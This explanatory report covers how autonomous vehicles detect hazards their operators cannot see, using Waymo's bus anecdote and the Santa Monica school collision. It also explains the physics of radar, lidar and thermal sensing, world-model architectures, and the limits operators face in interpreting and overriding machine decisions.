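# When an AI system senses more than its operators can and acts on patterns they cannot interpret

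## What the problem is, shown by a pedestrian behind a bus

Many vehicles and other machines now carry sensors that detect things people cannot see or hear, and software that has learned from data how to turn those signals into actions. Such a machine can react to a danger that nobody on board perceives. Its operator, the person responsible for supervising it (a driver, safety driver, pilot, crew member or remote assistant), then has to trust the action, question it, or override it by cancelling or replacing it. The operator may have only a second or two to do this, and the grounds for the action lie in sensor data and the internal numbers of a neural network. Most of the evidence on how people cope comes from road vehicles, though some of the best-studied cases come from aviation, air defence and medical imaging.

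In March 2026, Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, described a small and unusually clear example of the problem in *The 20-year journey to fully autonomous cars with Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo*, an episode of the podcast Cheeky Pint. A Waymo car was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a bus crossed in front of it and stopped, partly blocking the lane. The light turned green and the car began to edge around the bus. Its software then detected a pedestrian on the far side of the bus, and the car slowed and took a slightly wider path. A pedestrian emerged, and the car drove on.

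Dolgov later found the event in the car's log and did not believe it. None of the car's sensors can see through a bus. Radar should not pass through a large metal box, and the camera images showed only reflections and passengers in the bus windows, not the other side. The detection could have been noise or a coincidence. According to the Cheeky Pint transcript, it came from the lidar, a sensor that fires laser pulses and picks up their reflections. Pulses from the units at the edges of the car had bounced under the bus and returned a faint, very noisy trace of moving feet. The software inferred a likely pedestrian from that trace and had enough data to predict what the person would do next.

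This account comes from the company itself and deserves some caution. Dolgov repeated it at an investors' event that spring, and the summary in Training Data's *Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov* (2026) gives the same cause, but his repeating the story does not corroborate it. He also did not explain how anyone tied the detection to the feet. The trace in the log shows that the software could have used those returns. To show that it did, an engineer would delete them from the recording, run the software again and check whether it still detects the pedestrian. Waymo may well have done this. If not, it remains possible that something else contributed to the detection. Software trained on many stopped buses might expect people near them anyway, and Waymo (2021) described its perception system as making inferences about things it cannot currently sense, such as a car that has passed out of view behind a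 truck.

Waymo's executives also have reason to select stories in which lidar prevents a collision, because the company sells a service built on lidar and competes with Tesla, which uses only cameras. *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) reports a similar story. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, showed a conference audience video in which lidar had detected people about to step into the road when the cameras had not. He also showed a woman preparing to walk around a stopped bus into the car's path. These were company videos as well. Neither executive gave the most useful number, which is how often the cars slow beside a bus with nobody behind it.

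Sometimes the early warning does not come. On 23 January 2026, near a school in Santa Monica, California, a nine-year-old got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. A driverless Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. These facts come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, which had not yet determined a cause. Waymo's *A Commitment to Transparency and Road Safety* (2026) says the car detected the child as she began to emerge from behind the SUV and had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her. Waymo does not claim that the car detected any trace of her earlier. A hidden hazard, as the term is used here, is a danger that the system's sensors or network data indicate and the operator cannot perceive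 at that moment. By Waymo's account, the child did not fit this definition before she stepped out, because she was hidden from the system too.

### What the car receives and what it makes of it

Lidar measures the distance to surfaces point by point, which gives the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance more coarsely, but it also measures velocity directly through the Doppler effect, as Dolgov points out in an interview quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026). A thermal infrared camera measures the heat radiation that people, animals and engines give off. A vehicle network carries radio messages in which other cars or roadside equipment report their own measurements, such as their position and speed. Dolgov lists cameras, lidar, radar and microphones as the sensors on Waymo's cars, so the car beside the bus used neither infrared nor network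 messages.

Sensor fusion combines these signals into one estimate of the scene. In an example Waymo gave in 2021, a stop sign appears in the camera image, and lidar can help establish that it is only a reflection in a shop window or a picture on the back of a bus. Dolgov says that each sensor in Waymo's system has its own encoder, a network that turns raw data into numbers, and that all the encoders feed a system that forms one joint view, rather than each sensor producing its own result for comparison. A signal too weak to count for much alone can still change the joint estimate. But there may be no separate lidar result of "pedestrian" to show a driver alongside a camera result of "clear".

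Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford policy brief, use the term "world model" for an AI system that forms its own picture of its surroundings and uses it to forecast what would follow from a given action. They trace the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry a small-scale model of reality in which they try out actions first. In a car, the term means a learned model that keeps an internal state of the surroundings and predicts how that state will change, including in response to the car's own driving. Beside the bus, the state came to include a person whom nobody could see, and the prediction had to cover both where that person would walk and how much room a wider path would leave. (The product that Waymo (2026) calls the Waymo World Model is something else: a simulator that generates virtual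 traffic for training and testing. It does not run in the car.)

Much of that internal state takes the form of a latent representation, a list of numbers that a neural network uses to encode a scene. No person has assigned the numbers a meaning. The network develops the encoding during training because it helps with the task. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that produces both embeddings, which is another word for latent representations, and objects and semantics, which people can read. Dolgov gave engineering reasons for keeping the readable layer: it makes simulation more efficient, allows extra safety checks while the car drives, and helps specify what counts as good driving in training. Collison suggested that a person behind a bus does not exist in the pixels, so the case would be hard or even impossible for a system that works purely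 from pixels to steering. Dolgov would not call it impossible, only very difficult in practice.

The readable layer let Dolgov see at once in the log that the software had placed a pedestrian behind the bus, but he could not see why it had done so.

### Three gaps between the machine and its operator

Suppose a driver had been supervising that car, with a green light ahead and a bus filling half the windscreen. Several obstacles would have kept the driver from knowing the reason for slowing down. This report separates them into three gaps because each calls for a different remedy. The division and the names are the report's own.

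The sensing gap is that the operator never receives the signal the machine uses. A detector in the car picked up the laser light that came back from under the bus, but no person saw it. The remedy for this gap is to present the signal in a form people can perceive. For example, a thermal camera can detect someone walking on an unlit road beyond the headlights and show the image on a dashboard screen, where most drivers will recognise the bright upright shape without further help.

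The feet under the bus are a harder case. If the car had put its lidar returns on that same screen, the driver would have seen some flickering dots near the ground. This is the reading gap, where the operator can be shown the signal but cannot read what the model has made of it. Few people are better placed to read such data than Dolgov, who joined the project in 2009 as one of its first engineers. Even with the whole log in front of him, he first suspected a fluke. To close the gap, operators need a way to translate the model's internal representation into terms that people use and evidence that the translation is true, neither of which a bigger screen would provide.

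Even a perfect translation leaves a time gap, because the signal and its meaning can't be explained before action is needed. At 17 mph, the speed of the car in Santa Monica, a vehicle covers about 7.6 metres every second, so a driver who spends two seconds reading a one-line message travels about 15 metres in that time. Dolgov said in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that "milliseconds really matter" when an object appears from behind a parked car. The remedies are to warn the driver earlier, where the sensors allow it, or to decide in advance who acts in such moments and explain afterwards.

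In Waymo's design, the gaps can compound. It pairs a fast part, which combines the sensor data, with a slower vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls such models too slow for real-time control. According to the company's 2025 description, the slower part works from camera data, and Dolgov says the cameras had no usable view of the pedestrian. If so, the part of the system best able to put a reason into words probably lacked the information to do so in this case.

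### Two ways to get it wrong

The driver can't tell whether the car is slowing for the feet of a pedestrian hidden behind the bus or for nothing. Seeing a green light and a lane that looks passable, the driver can override a correct decision to slow and press the accelerator just as the pedestrian steps out. The driver can also let the car brake for a hazard that doesn't exist, assuming the sensors must have found something.

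Dolgov first suspected noise or coincidence. That was a sensible guess, but a driver who made it and had a second to act might well have overridden the car when it was right. Hearing the story makes people more likely to trust the car when it is wrong, because anyone who knows about the feet under the bus can use them to excuse every strange manoeuvre the car makes later.

Which error is worse depends on the situation, and a little arithmetic shows how. Let *p* be the share of unexplained slowdowns that have a real hazard behind them, *H* the harm done by overriding one of those, and *C* the cost of going along with a false one. If the driver has nothing else to go on, leaving the car alone is the better policy when

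*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

If hitting a pedestrian counts as a thousand times worse than a needless slowdown, *p* has to exceed only about one in a thousand. The driver should therefore let the car slow down beside the bus even if the slowdown is nearly always unnecessary. Hard braking on a motorway with a lorry close behind may require a higher *p*, because *C* then includes the risk of a rear-end collision. A driver can learn almost nothing about *p* from one good anecdote.

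### With a driver and without one

All this assumes that someone can interfere, but Dolgov did not mention anyone at the wheel of the car that passed the bus. In a car with driver assistance (Level 2 on the scale of the engineering body SAE International), the system can steer and brake, but a person supervises throughout and remains responsible, so either error is possible at any moment. According to the NTSB report's summary of the standard, a Level 4 system handles all of the driving within set areas or conditions, and no driver has to be ready for a takeover, in which control passes from the system to a person. Some arrangements fall in between. Mathews reported that when Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, its safety drivers sat in the passenger seat.

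Dolgov regards driver assistance and full autonomy as different problems, and he thinks it deceptive to place them on one scale of difficulty. Collison had suggested that the industry's work on the two would converge. Waymo has a commercial interest in the answer. But the distinction holds for the operator's role whoever is right about the engineering, because a person who may have to act within a second needs different information from one who cannot act in time.

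A driverless car has remote assistants instead of a driver. They respond to its requests for help or suggest a course, but they don't steer it. After the collision in Santa Monica, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb. Nobody in Michigan could have blocked the braking or started it sooner. The choice between trusting the machine and overruling it is now made before the moment of danger, by the people who decide what the car may do unsupervised, and afterwards, by those who, like Dolgov, read the log.

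Software now does some of the checking. Waymo's cars carry a separate safety system that tests every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and can stop the car from taking one that breaks a rule or risks a collision. Waymo presents this system as an answer to the black-box problem. But a slow, wide path round a bus breaks no rule whether or not anyone is standing behind the bus, so such a check would probably allow it.

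## How radar, lidar, infrared and networked data reveal hidden hazards

The car beside the bus most needed an early sign that somebody was there, and a safety check that tests a car's path against physical limits and traffic law cannot provide one. How much an early sign helps depends on the physics of stopping.

### What a second is worth

A car moving at speed *v* travels *v* × *t* during the reaction time *t*, before the brakes engage, and then another *v*² / (2*a*) while braking at deceleration *a*. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), braking hard at 7 m/s², the braking distance is 13.8 m. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs 34.6 m in total to stop, and an automated system that reacts in 0.2 seconds needs 16.6 m.

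Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 m ahead. The automated system stops with more than 8 m to spare. The driver travels 20.8 m before braking and hits the pedestrian at about 42 km/h. One extra second of warning adds 13.9 m, so the driver gets the first sign at 38.9 m and stops about 4 m short with the same reflexes and brakes. The extra second adds the same distance on a wet road, although the car takes longer to stop there. An automated system can cut very little from its reaction time, so it can gain much more only by detecting the hazard earlier or driving more slowly.

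### Radar

A car's radar emits radio waves about four millimetres long and times their echoes. An object moving towards the radar returns the echo at a slightly higher frequency, and this Doppler shift equals twice the object's speed divided by the wavelength. An adult walking towards a 76 GHz radar at 1.4 m/s raises the frequency by about 700 hertz. The radar can use this shift to measure speed by day or night, whereas a person has to watch an object for a while to judge how fast it is moving. But the shift reflects only motion along the line between radar and object. Someone crossing the road at right angles to that line produces almost no shift, except from their swinging arms and legs.

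Radar can also detect people and objects behind obstacles, which engineers call non-line-of-sight sensing. A painted wall scatters visible light in all directions because it is rough compared with the light's wavelength, but it is fairly smooth compared with radar waves four millimetres long and reflects them like a mirror. The side of a car does the same. The radar can therefore pick up a person who is out of sight by bouncing waves off a surface that faces them both.

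A radar echo doesn't show whether the signal bounced off another surface on its way. The receiver measures the direction the echo came from and the distance it travelled, and the simplest interpretation is that it travelled in a straight line. If the signal travels 12 m to a parked car and another 1.5 m to a child in the gap beside it, the radar places the child 13.5 m away in the direction of the car, which is inside the car. This false position is called a ghost object. If the software has the position of the reflecting surface, it can use the ghost to calculate where the child is. Otherwise, it may discard the point as impossible or brake for a person who is somewhere else.

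*Radar-Based NLoS Pedestrian Localization for Darting-Out Scenarios Near Parked Vehicles* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to find the reflecting surfaces while driving. It focuses on straight roads lined with parked cars. Drivers slow down at blind corners, but on these roads they often assume they have a clear view, even though a child can run out of any gap. A stored map doesn't help because the parked cars change from hour to hour.

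Their software first finds vehicles in the image from a single front camera and estimates their distance. It fits a rectangle of standard car size to the one or two sides of each vehicle that the camera can see. Distances estimated from one image are rough, so the software shifts each rectangle until its edges lie close to as many stationary radar points as possible. Finally, it draws a line from the radar to every moving point. If the line crosses a parked car, the software treats the point as a reflection and mirrors it across the car's surface to where the person should be.

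This makes the radar dependent on the camera. If the image software misses a parked car, the system mistakes the reflected signal for a direct one and puts the pedestrian in the wrong place. Kim and colleagues reduce the problem by averaging the positions of the parked cars over five frames. They also freeze those positions once a pedestrian appears, because the pedestrian can disturb the measurements. This seems reasonable for the moment before a child runs out, but less so if one of the parked cars is pulling away.

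The team tested the method on data from real urban roads and reported that it detected pedestrians earlier. The previous work they describe dealt with easier cases. Palffy and colleagues combined radar with stereo cameras, but the pedestrian's head had to be visible behind the vehicle. Shen and colleagues used radar echoes off the ground to find fully hidden pedestrians, but assumed a single parked vehicle with enough space behind it.

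Laboratory results are much more precise, partly because the reflecting surface does not move. In *Doppler-aided Position-Velocity Tracking of Hidden Objects using mmWave Radar*, Cheon, Garg and Dave (2026) pointed a stationary radar at a drywall panel and drove a small robot around an area roughly 1.5 m square, outside the radar's direct view. The signal bounced off the wall to reach the robot, then off the wall again to return to the radar. They recorded 576 runs, which combined twelve paths with three speeds, four starting positions and four versions of the robot, some covered in foam board or crumpled foil. A small neural network learned to estimate the robot's position and velocity from eight consecutive radar frames, or 0.4 seconds of data. On recordings not used in training, the average error was 8.95 cm in position and 1.75 cm/s in velocity. The method also worked on a moving person.

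The team measured the empty scene beforehand and removed every signal that did not exceed the usual background by three standard deviations. A car would not have an empty street to measure first. The robot's top speed was 1 m/s, slower than most adults walk, and the errors grew with speed, from under 4 cm along each axis at 0.25 m/s to more than 6 cm at 1 m/s. Errors of that size hardly matter for braking, because a car could act on a position that was half a metre out. The rates at which the radar misses a person altogether or reports one in an empty gap matter far more, and an average position error measures neither.

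Cheon and colleagues also note that the Doppler signal can weaken when the target slows, turns or stops. A child who waits between two parked cars before running may therefore produce the weakest signal when a warning would be most useful.

### Lidar

Lidar measures distance by timing the echoes of its laser pulses, which are usually in the near infrared. Light travels 30 cm in a nanosecond and has to go out and back, so each nanosecond of delay corresponds to 15 cm of distance. The beam is narrow enough to trace a person's outline, and because the sensor supplies its own light, it can do this on a road too dark for a driver to see.

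Looking round obstacles is harder with light than with radar, because most surfaces scatter a laser pulse in all directions and very little of it survives several bounces. Cheon and colleagues use radar partly because optical methods that rely on such weak returns need long recordings, which limits their range and their use in real time. They note that newer systems have made progress with consumer-grade lidar by combining many frames. This is easier in a slow car, because successive sweeps cover nearly the same scene. The car in San Francisco was edging round the bus when it picked up the faint trace of feet. At 50 km/h, a car whose lidar makes ten sweeps a second moves 1.4 m between sweeps.

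Stray returns also make lidar detect objects where there are none. When a pulse hits a shop window, part of it may pass through and measure something inside the shop. Another part may bounce off the glass and hit a pedestrian on the pavement, whom the lidar then places behind the window, just as radar places a hidden child inside a parked car. Smooth glass or standing water can deflect a pulse so completely that no echo comes back. The software must then interpret the missing return as either empty space or a surface it cannot measure, and a wrong guess can be dangerous.

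Fog weakens a lidar pulse on the way out and again on the way back. One standard meteorological measure of visibility in fog is the distance over which a beam of light loses 95% of its strength. If that distance is 100 m, a pulse that travels to a pedestrian 50 m away and back returns with about a twentieth of the strength it would have in clear air. For a pedestrian 100 m away, the figure is about one four-hundredth. Droplets near the car also reflect light back to the sensor, which can look like a solid object just ahead. Fog can therefore remove much of the large advantage that lidar has over a driver's eyes on a clear night.

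### Thermal infrared

A thermal camera sends out no signal and needs no headlights or street lamps, because it detects the heat radiation that people emit. This radiation is strongest at wavelengths of around ten micrometres, far too long for the eye to detect.

A thermal infrared camera's usefulness for detecting people depends on how much their temperature differs from the background's. An ideal radiator gives off heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. On that basis, bare skin at 33°C radiates about 47% more than a background at 5°C, but only 4% more than one at 30°C. On a hot day, a sunlit road can be warmer than the person crossing it, who then appears as a dark shape on a bright surface. A detector trained mainly on bright figures against cold roads may miss that shape. Clothing also reduces the contrast, because the outside of a thick coat is much closer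 to air temperature than the skin beneath it.

The gain on a cold, unlit road can still be large. A driver at 80 km/h might see someone in dark clothes only 50 m ahead. With the same reaction time and braking as before, stopping takes 68.6 m, so the car hits the person at about 58 km/h. A thermal camera that detects the person at 100 m gives the driver 2.25 seconds more. These distances are illustrative. A night-time test should measure the distance at which the system begins to detect each person continuously, on warm nights as well as cold ones, because the share of pedestrians found in a set of thermal images does not give the warning time.

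Distance also makes people hard to recognise. In a thermal camera with 640 pixels across a 40-degree view, each pixel covers about 11 cm at 100 m, so an adult is roughly 15 pixels tall and four or five wide. A warm post or an animal seen from the front can look similar. The image alone does not show how far away the object is, so the system has to estimate the distance or get it from radar or lidar.

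Thermal cameras can show people in the dark but not people behind a bus, because metal blocks heat radiation and the camera detects only the heat of the bus itself. Ordinary glass also blocks heat radiation, so a car's thermal camera has to sit outside the windscreen or behind a special window.

### Reports from other vehicles and the roadside

A person hidden from one car by a bus may be in full view of a car coming the other way. If cars transmit only their own position and speed, they can alert each other to their presence but not to a child who carries no transmitter. In cooperative perception, vehicles and roadside units also share what their sensors have detected. Kim and colleagues mention schemes in which the leading car shares its view with the cars behind it. This gives the receiving car information from another position, which better sensors of its own could not provide.

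A car can send other cars raw sensor data, the internal numbers that its neural network computes from that data, or a finished list of objects. A list is small enough to send quickly, and people can read it, but it omits any faint return that the sender's software didn't classify as an object. Sending the internal numbers preserves more of the evidence, but both cars then need networks that encode scenes in compatible ways, and drivers can't interpret the numbers.

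Every report is slightly out of date. If 200 milliseconds pass between the measurement and its use, a child running at 3 m/s has moved 60 cm and a car at 50 km/h has moved 2.8 m. The receiver can correct for much of this if the message carries an accurate time stamp and the child keeps running in the same direction. Position errors are often worse. The sender reports the child's position relative to itself, so any error in its own position or heading carries over into the message. A one-degree heading error shifts a person 50 m away by almost 90 cm, and a 2 m error in the sender's position can move someone from the pavement into the traffic lane. When two cars report the same child with different errors, the receiver may count two children.

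Cars can also receive false messages. A digital signature can show that a message came from a registered device and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the reported child exists. A device that is faulty or controlled by an attacker can still sign false reports. Comparing a report with what other cars detect can help, but this defence is weakest where cooperative perception is most useful. If only one roadside camera can see behind the bus, no other observer can confirm or contradict its report. A car that requires confirmation will then ignore the only useful warning, while one that accepts every signed report will brake for hazards that an attacker has made up.

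Networked data is also available only where the networks exist. Kim and colleagues cite the lack of infrastructure and the cost of maintaining it as reasons to improve what a car can detect by itself. Much research on cooperative perception uses simulated or recorded drives, in which the experimenter controls the delay and position error. These tests can measure how much another viewpoint would help, but not how often a driver on an ordinary street would meet another equipped car in the right place.

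### The collision in Santa Monica

The collision near the Santa Monica school shows how little time any of these methods may have to detect a hazard. At about 8.30 am, the Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left, empty, into 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. According to the NTSB, the child came from the right rear door of the last vehicle in the queue and crossed behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car hit her near its right headlight, on the side farther from the queue, so she had already crossed most of the car's width.

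The weather was clear, the road was dry, and darkness played no part. The Suburban blocked the car's view of the child, and by Waymo's account the car detected her only as she began to emerge. The NTSB's preliminary findings confirm the starting speed of 17 mph and the braking but don't give an impact speed, so the figure of under 6 mph comes only from Waymo.

Waymo also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If that figure and the car's 6 mph are both right, the car struck her with less than a fifth of the energy, because energy rises with the square of speed. But Waymo did not state in its announcement what reaction time the model assumes. If car and driver both brake at 7 m/s², the difference in speed would correspond to the driver braking about 0.3 seconds later, which is a believable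 advantage for the car over an alert person.

The comparison assumes that the person would also have been driving at 17 mph, and this matters more than the reaction time. Braking distance grows with the square of speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph, as the car did, takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6², or 253, while stopping from 15 mph takes one proportional to 15², or 225. With the same reaction time, the same constant braking and the same distance to the child at first sight, a car that had started at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching her. The actual car would also have stopped in time if it had begun to brake about a tenth of a second earlier. This is a rough calculation from Waymo's own figures, since real braking builds up gradually and the child was moving too, but it suggests that a slightly slower approach would have prevented the collision without any sensor that could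 detect her behind the Suburban.

The car hit her where the speed limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened its own investigation on 28 January. According to the opening notice, *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency would examine whether the car had used appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. That question is separate from how quickly the car braked, since a careful driver who cannot see behind a row of cars outside a school slows down in case a child is there.

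NHTSA's notice describes the child as running from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB, which had video from the car and from a school surveillance camera, later placed the SUV in a queue at a stop sign. A roadside sensor might send a car this kind of footage in real time. The school camera recorded at least the queue, but its footage went to investigators afterwards, not to the car. It is unclear whether the camera showed the child early enough to help, but by the calculation above, a warning would not have needed to arrive much sooner.

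The NTSB's March findings did not determine the cause. Later in the year, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report on a separate NHTSA inquiry, mentioned the Santa Monica investigation but gave no outcome. NHTSA had asked Waymo how its cars detect and classify children and what decision-making led to any collision. Where video alone could not fully explain the driving behaviour, it also asked for views of the perception and planning that had influenced the car. The public copy of Waymo's reply reproduces these requests but shows no answers beneath them.

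## How a world model turns faint signals into an action

NHTSA's questions to Waymo concerned what happens between a sensor reading and braking. In a car with a latent world model, four parts turn sensor data into an action. An encoder compresses the data into a latent representation, and a dynamics model predicts the next representation for a given action. A cost function or scoring network rates the predicted futures, sometimes with a decoder that turns them back into a form people can read. A planner then picks the action with the best rating.

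### Choosing a path by predicting what follows

*End-to-End Driving with Online Trajectory Evaluation via BEV World Model* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a research system called WoTE that works this way. Suppose WoTE were driving the car behind the bus.

The encoder would turn the camera images and lidar points into a grid over the ground around the car, with a list of numbers in each cell. The grid can be as coarse as 8 by 8. If it covered an area 64 m across, each cell would represent a square 8 m wide, and all the information about a pedestrian in that square would have to be in that cell's list of numbers.

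WoTE starts from a fixed set of candidate paths, which Li and colleagues obtained by grouping similar human drives. It then adjusts each path to the scene. One path might pass the bus quickly and another go around it slowly, leaving more room. The dynamics model predicts the grid a moment later from the current grid and one path, then uses that prediction to compute the next one. It does this for all the paths in parallel.

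Another network then scores each path on similarity to human driving, collision avoidance, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress. The formula adds the logarithms of several of these scores, so rapid progress can hardly make up for a collision-avoidance score near zero. If the predicted grids for the brisk path contain a pedestrian in front of the car, the slow path should score higher.

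A recorded drive shows only what happened on the path the driver took, so Li and colleagues used a traffic simulator to generate the outcomes of other paths for training. They also trained a decoder that turns a grid into a labelled map of roads, vehicles and pedestrians. An engineer could run it on a predicted grid and see a pedestrian behind the bus, but the map would not show which lidar returns led to that prediction.

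### The equations of a recurrent state-space model

WoTE builds its grid from current sensor data, but a faint trace that comes and goes calls for memory. The recurrent state-space model provides it. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced it in a system called PlaNet, which controlled simulated robots. A later system, DreamerV3, also learned to play video games. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, write its world model as six equations:

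- Sequence model: *h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *z*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁)
- Encoder: *z*ₜ ∼ *q*(*z*ₜ | *h*ₜ, *x*ₜ)
- Dynamics predictor: *ẑ*ₜ ∼ *p*(*ẑ*ₜ | *h*ₜ)
- Reward predictor: *r̂*ₜ ∼ *p*(*r̂*ₜ | *h*ₜ, *z*ₜ)
- Continue predictor: *ĉ*ₜ ∼ *p*(*ĉ*ₜ | *h*ₜ, *z*ₜ)
- Decoder: *x̂*ₜ ∼ *p*(*x̂*ₜ | *h*ₜ, *z*ₜ)

The subscript *t* counts time steps, *x*ₜ is the sensor data at step *t*, and *a*ₜ is the action. The latent representation *z*ₜ describes the current moment. The memory *h*ₜ is a list of numbers that the network *f* computes from the previous step's memory, representation and action. The sign ∼ means "drawn at random from", the bar means "given", and *q* and *p* are probability distributions that neural networks compute. A hat marks a prediction. The reward *r*ₜ measures success at the task, *c*ₜ is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends, and *x̂*ₜ is a reconstruction of the sensor data.

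The dynamics predictor gives the distribution of *z*ₜ before the new sensor data arrive, and the encoder gives it afterwards. The 2018 paper compares the model to a Kalman filter, a standard tracking method that predicts where an object will be and then corrects the prediction with a measurement. When the model looks ahead, it has no sensor data, so it runs the sequence model and the dynamics predictor repeatedly with a candidate series of actions and adds up the predicted rewards.

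The memory is deterministic and the representation is random because Hafner and colleagues found that planning needed both. A purely deterministic model can predict only one future, while a purely random one has trouble retaining information over many steps. In the bus example, a model with both could retain a trace of the feet from half a second earlier and still allow for the possibility that the person steps out or waits.

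The loss, the error that training tries to reduce, has two parts. One penalises poor reconstructions and poor reward predictions, which favours keeping detail. The other penalises the difference between the dynamics predictor's distribution and the encoder's, which favours representations that are easy to predict. The representation is likely to keep a faint signal only if doing so reduces the first penalty by more than it increases the second.

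PlaNet chooses actions by sampling many action sequences, predicting their rewards, generating new sequences similar to the best ones, and repeating. It then acts, and plans again when the next observation arrives. To save time, it samples only one future for each sequence. That worked for simulated robots but would be dangerous in a car. If the model gives a hidden pedestrian a 10% probability, about nine out of ten sampled futures will contain no pedestrian.

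PlaNet's decoder helps to train the model but isn't used for planning, so the system compares futures without generating images of them. DreamerV3 trains a separate network, the actor, on futures generated by the world model. The actor then picks each action directly from *h*ₜ and *z*ₜ, without comparing futures. If a car that worked this way slowed down, an engineer looking for the alternatives it had considered would find no list of rejected paths, because the car would not have computed one.

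### Predicting without reconstructing

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPA) drop the reconstruction of sensor data altogether. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, give a simple version:

- Encoder: *z*ₜ = enc(*o*ₜ)
- Predictor: *ẑ*ₜ₊₁ = pred(*z*ₜ, *a*ₜ)
- Loss: ‖*ẑ*ₜ₊₁ − *z*ₜ₊₁‖² + *λR*

Here *o*ₜ is the observation, such as a camera image, and the double bars give the squared distance between the predicted representation and the one the encoder later computes from the real observation. If training minimised only this distance, the encoder could make every prediction perfect by giving every scene the same numbers, but the representations would be useless. The term *R* penalises this collapse by pushing the representations to spread out, and *λ* sets its weight. To plan, the system encodes an image of the goal and looks for the actions whose predicted final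 representation is closest to the goal's.

Training a JEPA model could either help or harm its detection of faint signals. A model trained to redraw an image can reduce its error more by getting the road and sky right than by reproducing a few dots near the ground. A JEPA model doesn't redraw the image, so it can use more of its representation for whatever helps predict the future. But its loss also does little to preserve details it can't predict. If the training drives rarely show what follows a flicker under a bus, the encoder may discard the flicker as noise.

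*AD-E2E-JEPA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to driving, using only a front camera. The system takes 0.8 seconds to predict the outcomes of 256 candidate paths, but a car at 50 km/h travels 11 m in that time. Earlier accurate models of this type took over a minute. The goals were about 20 m away on average, and the chosen paths ended 4.0 m from the right position, or 2.8 m when the system chose from 8,192 candidates.

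The goal was an image from later in the same recorded drive, which a car on the road would not have. The system can also get close to that image while driving unsafely, and Zhu and colleagues note that their planner does not explicitly optimise for safety. With 256 candidates, the system scored 84.1 on the driving benchmark NAVSIMv2 without its multiplicative safety terms and 67.3 with them.

For an operator, the main difference is that a JEPA model has no built-in decoder. An engineer can use DreamerV3's decoder to produce a possibly blurred image of the current state, but would have to train a separate tool to read a JEPA representation.

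### How weak evidence adds up

A network could learn to associate flickering dots under a bus with feet without anyone programming it to. Song, Liu and Skinner (2026), in *CRISP*, trained a network to predict upcoming lidar data from past camera and radar data. If a person steps out from behind a vehicle, the later lidar data contain that person, so the network reduces its training error by using any earlier cue that improves the prediction. In principle, it can learn to use cues that no engineer has noticed. Song and colleagues tested their system on standard driving tasks such as detection, tracking and planning, which do not directly measure whether it uses such cues.

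Once trained, their system runs without lidar and combines the radar's distance and Doppler information with the camera data in a single grid. They point out that most work on driving world models has left radar out. Even in their system, which includes it, nobody could point to a part of the grid that holds only the radar's contribution.

A short calculation shows how much difference combining signals can make. Suppose that in scenes like the one beside the bus, the odds that a person is about to step out are 1 to 1,000. The car then picks up a few lidar returns from under the bus, a radar echo off a parked car, and a report from an oncoming vehicle. Each of these is twenty times as likely if a person is there as if nobody is. If the signals are independent in both cases, the odds multiply:

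1/1,000 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 8.

Together, the three signals bring the odds to 8 to 1 in favour of a person, or 89%. One signal alone brings the odds only to 1 to 50, about 2%, and two bring the probability to 29%. A driver who saw only one of the signals would rightly be unconvinced.

Now suppose all three signals come from the same stray reflection. Perhaps the lidar and the radar both picked up the bus's shiny wheel hub, and the oncoming car reported the same hub. The second and third signals then add nothing, and the odds stay at 1 to 50. A system that multiplied them in anyway would put the probability at 89% instead of 2%. A system with memory can make the same error with a single sensor if it counts one reflection seen in ten successive frames as ten pieces of evidence.

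Errors in the individual ratios also compound. If each signal were only ten times as likely when a person is there, the three together would give even odds instead of 8 to 1.

A neural network learns from its training data how to weigh signals that occur together, rather than carrying out this multiplication explicitly. It can learn that two signals usually share a cause, but only for combinations the data cover well. A reflection that causes false readings in several sensors at once may be too rare for the network to have learned to discount it.

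A bus that completely hides the far side looks the same to the driver whether or not somebody is standing there. Seeing no one is equally likely in both cases, so it should not change the driver's estimate of the odds that someone is there. A driver who concludes from this view that the road is clear has treated missing information as evidence of absence.

An operator who sees only one sensor image may therefore not understand why the system acted. The lidar image alone supports a probability of 2%, and an operator who dismissed it would have judged that image correctly. Even with all three signals on the screen, the operator would need to know how rare such pedestrians are, how strongly each signal indicates one, and whether the signals have a common cause.

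The action alone doesn't reveal the probability either. By the earlier arithmetic, a probability of about one in a thousand can be enough to justify slowing down. In a car that follows that rule, the driver would feel the same gentle braking for the lidar trace alone, at 2%, as for all three signals, at 89%.

### What Waymo has published, and what Tesla has not

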